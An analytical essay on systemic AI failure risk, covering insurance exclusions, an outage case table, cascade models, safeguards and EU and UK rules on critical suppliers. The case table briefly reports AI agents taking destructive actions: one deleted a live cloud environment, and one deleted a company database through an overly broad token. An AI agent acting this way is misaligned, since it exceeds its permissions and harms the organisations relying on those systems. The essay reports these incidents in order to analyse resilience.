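In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes WR Berkley's proposed wording, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Verisk writes standard policy wording for American insurers. It took its first step toward excluding AI-related claims in 2026, according to Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises companies on getting insurers to pay.

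Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so a premium of $13,000 per company covers the losses in nearly every year.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, which fails once a century on average and costs each company $1 million when it does. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year the model fails and nothing in other years. At a premium of $13,000 per company, the insurer would need 77 years to collect that much, and the failure could come in the first year. If investors provide the $10 billion in advance and want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting it at risk, each company has to pay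 $50,000 a year on top of its expected annual loss of $10,000.

A single factory worth $10 billion could produce an equally large claim, but it is easier to insure. The insurer knows which factory it has covered and the most it can lose. It can also pass most of the risk to reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, because the other factories they cover are unlikely to burn down on the same day. When a widely used model fails, the reinsurers' other customers may file claims at the same time. The insurer may not know which of its customers use the model. Claims could also fall under several kinds of policy. Jones Day notes that either cyber or property insurance might cover an interruption caused by AI.

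Insurers can cover hurricanes, which also produce thousands of claims at once, because they have many decades of weather records and each hurricane damages only one region. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, says generative AI risks do not easily meet the usual criteria for insurability, mainly because the largest possible loss is too high, average losses are large and customers know more about their risks than insurers do.

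Some insurers may cover isolated AI failures but exclude shared ones. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb covers some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. CSIS, a Washington think tank partly funded by companies and governments, bases the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the US nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

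These exclusions don't mean that insurers consider such a failure likely, because an insurer has good reason to exclude even a one in 10,000 chance of a loss that would bankrupt it. The broadest exclusions may also have little to do with outages. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that insurers justified them by citing recent lawsuits. Exclusions also let an insurer sell AI cover separately later.

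### Warnings from AI researchers

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, told the Guardian in February 2026 that AI faced a real risk of a "Hindenburg" moment. The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in front of news cameras in 1937, and the disaster ended public interest in airship travel. Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports that the triggers he considers possible include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that brings down a major company. He thinks commercial pressure leads companies to release AI before testing it enough.

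Wooldridge's comparison to the Hindenburg is mainly about public confidence, and he attached no probability to it. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, so an accident could be as notorious and still be far smaller than a super blunder. His research funding has come largely from public bodies and a philanthropic foundation. He also writes popular books, including one published in May 2026, but he has no obvious financial interest in predicting a disaster.

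In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, warned of an AI "Chernobyl". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, describes this as only a matter of time, a claim that can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that, besides accidents, Hinton fears companies are creating "alien beings" that could threaten humanity.

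The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 governments, warns that AI agents make failures harder to stop because people have fewer chances to step in before harm occurs. It also warns that current methods don't make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. The 2025 edition warned that a flaw in one widely used model could cause simultaneous failures in finance and health care. These are judgements about how a failure could happen and include no estimate of how often. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also runs an AI safety non-profit.

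The best-known numerical forecasts are for a far worse event. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was about 2 per cent among people with strong forecasting records and 12 per cent among AI specialists. The question included deliberate harm and excluded almost every outage that would count as a super blunder, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk considered here.

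The lack of an AI-caused super blunder so far is weak evidence too. If such events come at random and at a steady rate, the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 rule out only rates above about three every four years, with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could still be one every two years or one every 2,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the danger stayed the same throughout, but companies began giving AI agents access to live systems on a large scale only towards the end of the period.

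## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AI acted directly on the system that failed in only two of the 15 cases below, and both of those failures stayed small.

| Case | AI's role | Shared component | Time to spread | Time to notice | Barrier that failed | What set the recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | None | Habit of two-digit years | Decades | Years in advance | Few; repairs mostly held | Staff already on duty |
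| North American blackout, 2003 | None | Connected grid | Minutes, at the end | Almost 90 minutes | Alarms | Restarting the grid |
| Flash crash, 2010 | None; simple programs | Linked markets | Minutes | Seconds, by automatic pause | Firms' separate pauses | Return of buyers |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None; simple program | One firm's order software | 45 minutes | Almost at once | Unconnected trading limit | Deciding to stop |
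| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Security software | 78 minutes | Under 78 minutes | File checks; no staged release | Repairs by hand |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | None identified | Connected grid | 90 seconds | Too late to act | Voltage control | Restarting the grid |
| Google, June 2025 | None reported | Policy data | Seconds | 2 minutes | Regional rollout | Remote switch, then overload |
| AWS, October 2025 | None; ordinary automation | Central database | Unclear | Unclear | Duplicate update programs | Backlog of work |
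| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | Agent deleted a live environment | Cost tool in China | Did not spread | Unclear | Permissions | Probably rebuilding |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Agent deleted a database | One firm's storage | 9 seconds | Unclear | Overly broad token | Finding backups |
| Virginia area, July 2026 | Indirect: AI adds demand | Data-centre settings | Almost at once | Within 9 minutes | Tolerance of voltage changes | Rebalancing the grid |
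| Microsoft 365, 2026 | None, says Microsoft | Gateway software | Under 2 hours | At once; cause took 8 hours | Partitions between servers | Restarting servers |
| Air traffic control, 2026 | None found | One data network | Unclear | Source took hours | No automatic block | Finding two sites |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2026 | Unproven | One bank's software | Unclear | Unclear | Probably release testing | Unclear |
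| NSA, 2026 | Probably helped find the flaw | One internal network | Unclear | Unclear | Probably patch testing | Partly staggered sign-ins |

### Four conditions for a large failure

The largest failures in the table met four conditions:

1. Many people or organisations relied on the same component or decision rule.
2. The failure spread faster than people could respond.
3. No boundary stopped it early.
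4. Recovery required work on individual machines, or needed the failed system itself.

The CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365 outages and the two blackouts met all four. The blackouts stopped at the edges of neighbouring grids, but only after tens of millions of people had lost power. They were also hard to end because most power stations need electricity to start.

Each of the other cases lacked at least one condition. Organisations had years to prepare for Y2K. Google could switch off its faulty code remotely, and a five-second pause stopped the fall in E-Mini prices. In Virginia the rest of the grid absorbed the shock. The air traffic network recovered once engineers had blocked two sites. The AI agents that deleted systems acted quickly and no effective boundary stopped them, but few other organisations depended on what they deleted.

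This sorting involves some judgement. The AWS outage of October 2025, for example, could count as meeting three conditions or all four. It disrupted many services and was slow to repair, but it began in one region while other regions kept working.

Sharing a component can make outages larger without making them more common. The Week's *Blackouts* describes a failure in late 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that protects and routes traffic for many websites. One file doubled in size and spread across Cloudflare's network, disrupting ChatGPT and a New Jersey transport app. Experts cited in the article did not think outages were becoming more frequent. They blamed the dependence of so many businesses on a few suppliers.

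Famous cases also give a misleading picture of ordinary failures, because few people write about errors that stay small. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) provides a broader sample. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. About a third affected more than one country, and only a tenth involved cybersecurity. Spain's market regulator, the CNMV, adds in its *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026) that two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption, though they were serious enough to report.

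### The spread threshold

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first causes R more, those cause R × R, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 5 when R is 0.8 and 20 when R is 0.95. A small change in R therefore changes the total much more when R is close to 1. If R is above 1, the failures can continue until no vulnerable systems are left.

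A chain of failures can die out even when R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1. If each failure is equally likely to cause three more or none, R is 1.5, but about 62 per cent of chains still die out on their own. The chance that five separate chains all die out is about 9 per cent, so a short run of minor incidents doesn't prove that R is below 1.

Speed, uniformity and boundaries all affect R. In a simple model,

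R = systems reached per minute × minutes before someone cuts the connection × share of those systems with the same weakness

If a failed system reaches one other system a minute for ten minutes, and 20 per cent of those systems share its weakness, R is 2. Doubling the speed raises R to 4. At the original speed, R would fall to 0.8 if the connection were cut after four minutes, the vulnerable share were reduced to 8 per cent, or a boundary blocked 60 per cent of the connections. Cutting the connection time and the vulnerable share by a third each, and blocking a third of the connections, would together lower R to about 0.6. AI agents could raise R by acting faster, using the same model or having access to more systems.

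A common cause can make many systems fail at the start. The expected total number of failures is then the number of these initial failures divided by 1 − R, as in the earlier formula for forced share sales.

In the CrowdStrike outage, R was close to zero because a crashed computer did not crash its neighbours. The outage was large because it began with 8.5 million failures. In the July 2026 event around Virginia, the first 2,970 MW of lost demand led to the loss of another 1,099 MW, which gives an R of about 0.37. If R had stayed the same, further waves would have added about 650 MW in total, but PJM reported only two waves.

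R can also change during a failure. When servers share a fixed amount of traffic, each one that fails leaves more work for the others, so R rises. Engineers who estimate R from the first few failures could wrongly conclude that the cascade will stop.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly follows another and there is little slack. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled,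 so its staff usually have time to sort out a mistake.

Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents by adding complexity. The Microsoft outage fits his theory well, because routine maintenance and a normal failover helped trigger it. The air traffic failure may fit too. The maker of the new routers insisted "They did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). If that is right, the cause was either how people had set the routers up or how the equipment worked together, and only the second would clearly support Perrow. CrowdStrike's error fits less well, since it was a simple mismatch that an ordinary check could have caught.

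Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to contradict Perrow. Air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and some nuclear power stations ran dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, reported small errors and, in busy periods, let the person who knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. The controllers who landed about 3,500 aircraft during the 2026 network failure are a good example of what such organisations can do.

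Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow's supporters can say that an organisation that has had no accidents has been lucky so far, while his critics can say that one that has had an accident was not highly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in a 1993 book on the safety of American nuclear weapons. He found a worrying number of near-accidents and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

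Whether an AI agent's error could cause a catastrophic failure probably depends on how people use the agent. High reliability requires staff who know a system well and have time to correct mistakes. An agent that changes a live system in seconds leaves them little time, but one that proposes changes for the next day leaves them plenty.

Operators can also loosen the coupling. During its outage, Microsoft extended the time its email service would keep trying to deliver a message, from 24 hours to 48, El Cronista reports. This gave engineers another day to restore service before messages started to fail.

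### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications networks, which in turn need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this kind of mutual dependence. Each point in one network needs a partner in the other, so when a point fails, its partner fails too. This may cut off more points in the second network, whose partners then fail in the first.

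In a single network with randomly placed links, a large connected part survives as long as each point has more than one link on average. Two interdependent networks need about 2.45. In this model, the share of points that stay connected is the largest solution of

share = (1 − e^(−k × share))²

where k is the average number of links. For a single network, the same equation applies without the square.

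| Average links per point | Single network still connected | Interdependent networks still connected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| 2.4 | 88% | 0% |

A small loss of links hardly affects the single network but destroys the pair. The collapse is sudden, so operators might have little warning that they were near the limit.

Buldyrev's team also found that highly connected hubs protect a single network from random failures but make interdependent networks more vulnerable. Random failures usually hit points with few connections, which does little damage to a single network. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on such a point in the other and fail with it.

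The model assumes random links, which real networks don't have. It also leaves out that a power station can often run for a while without communications and that people can make repairs during a cascade. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a related paper, also considers networks that only partly depend on each other. Related work found that collapse becomes gradual when few enough points in one network need a partner in the other. This is why batteries and manual controls are useful even if they can keep only part of a system running. The exact threshold of 2.45 can't be applied to a real grid, but the model is a good reason to test power and communications together as well as separately.

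### Safeguards and what they cost

Each of the four conditions has at least one matching safeguard, but all of them have costs.

| Condition | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component or rule | Varied suppliers | More training, testing and incompatible equipment |
| Fast spread | Staged release | Slower delivery of urgent fixes |
| Fast spread | Emergency stop | Loss of useful service |
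| No working boundary | Separate partitions | More spare capacity |
| Recovery by hand or through the failed system | Manual operation | Extra staff and regular practice |

Variety can help only if people can use the alternative. ITPro reports that Microsoft described its two gateways as "independent and heterogeneous", but Exchange Online could not switch between them during the outage. Mixed equipment also creates new ways to fail. L3Harris blamed the air traffic failure on incompatible routers, according to WPXI. Identical routers would have avoided that conflict, but a single defect might have affected them all.

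A backup may also share the fault. In January 2023 the FAA halted departures for about 90 minutes after somebody damaged a file in the system that sends safety notices to pilots. Technicians switched to the backup, but it read the same damaged file and failed too, according to Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by 2 contractors* (2023). A backup does little to protect against bad data unless it has an earlier, clean copy.

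Partitions cost more because they can't share spare capacity. Suppose ten groups of users each make an average of 100 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 10. If each group has its own partition, with an allowance of three standard deviations for busy periods, the ten partitions need capacity for 1,300 requests a second in total. A shared system with the same allowance needs only about 1,095 if the groups' busy periods are independent. The extra expense of about 19 per cent more capacity may be justified for a hospital service but not for an internal reporting tool.

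Some precautions are easier to take. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA usually did maintenance at remote sites during the day, and that after the 2026 ground stop it said it would reconsider the timing. A bad installation at night would affect fewer flights, though working at night wouldn't prevent one.

Recovery can also take longer than the repair. During a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2024, Microsoft said its fix had reached about 98 per cent of affected systems by noon, but two hours later it was still restarting machines manually and reporting delays (UPI, *Microsoft still trying to fix software glitches on Teams, Outlook platforms*, 2024). Operators should rehearse a full restart as well as installing a fix.

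### What European and British rules require

Financial regulators in the EU and Britain now supervise some shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical functions, firms must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and they must have a tested plan for leaving it. They must also weigh the costs and benefits of using several suppliers, but they don't have to use more than one.

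In November 2025, ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first 19 suppliers under direct supervision. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30.

A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. For a company with €365 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months. A supplier that rejects a safety recommendation doesn't face these penalties, but it has 60 days to explain its decision, and supervisors must name it publicly if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to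 stop using the service.

Supervisors can inspect sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities don't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives the EU over American cloud companies.

Britain's rules took effect in January 2025 but apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. The first four suppliers designated were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

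These suppliers must test changes to their most important services before making them. The Bank of England (2024) also expects them to plan how they would respond to a failed change, for example by reversing it, and to consider whether their backups can handle a sudden peak in demand. Within 12 months of designation, they must map what each of these services depends on and prepare a plan for major incidents. Microsoft's email service failed four months after the rules began to apply to it, so its map and plan were not due for another eight months. The rules cover only services to financial firms, although hospitals may benefit if they use the same servers.

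The Bank cites many firms' reliance on one AI model as an example of a weakness that could threaten the financial system. Yet the Treasury has not designated any company that mainly develops AI models as a critical supplier. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the chair of Parliament's Treasury committee thinks the Treasury may eventually need to. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers. New British reporting rules that take effect in March 2027 should help regulators see which suppliers many firms share. The EU plans to review its criteria for critical suppliers in 2027, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*.

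Neither set of rules requires firms to use different AI models. They deal more directly with boundaries and recovery than with uniformity.

### When stopping an AI system causes an outage

An order to stop using a supplier could itself cut off a service that people need, and so could switching off an AI system that an organisation depends on. Suppose an AI model sorts 1,000 hospital referrals a day and starts putting 2 per cent of them in the wrong queue. If the hospital switches it off, the remaining staff can sort only 300 a day. After three days, 2,100 referrals would be unsorted, whereas the model would have misplaced about 60.

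Whether to stop the model depends on which patients those 60 are. If they include people with suspected cancer, the hospital might keep the model running but have staff check every referral that mentions cancer. If the model could give patients a dangerous drug, the hospital should immediately disconnect it from prescribing, even if that causes delays.

The risk is greater when many organisations use the same model. If its developer shuts it down everywhere to stop an error, every service that depends on it could fail together. Restoring an older version would avoid this if the older version is safe. Otherwise, customers need another way to do the work, prepared before the emergency. A hospital could test its fallback by running one department without the model for a day each month. Some patients would wait longer on those days, but the staff would stay in practice.
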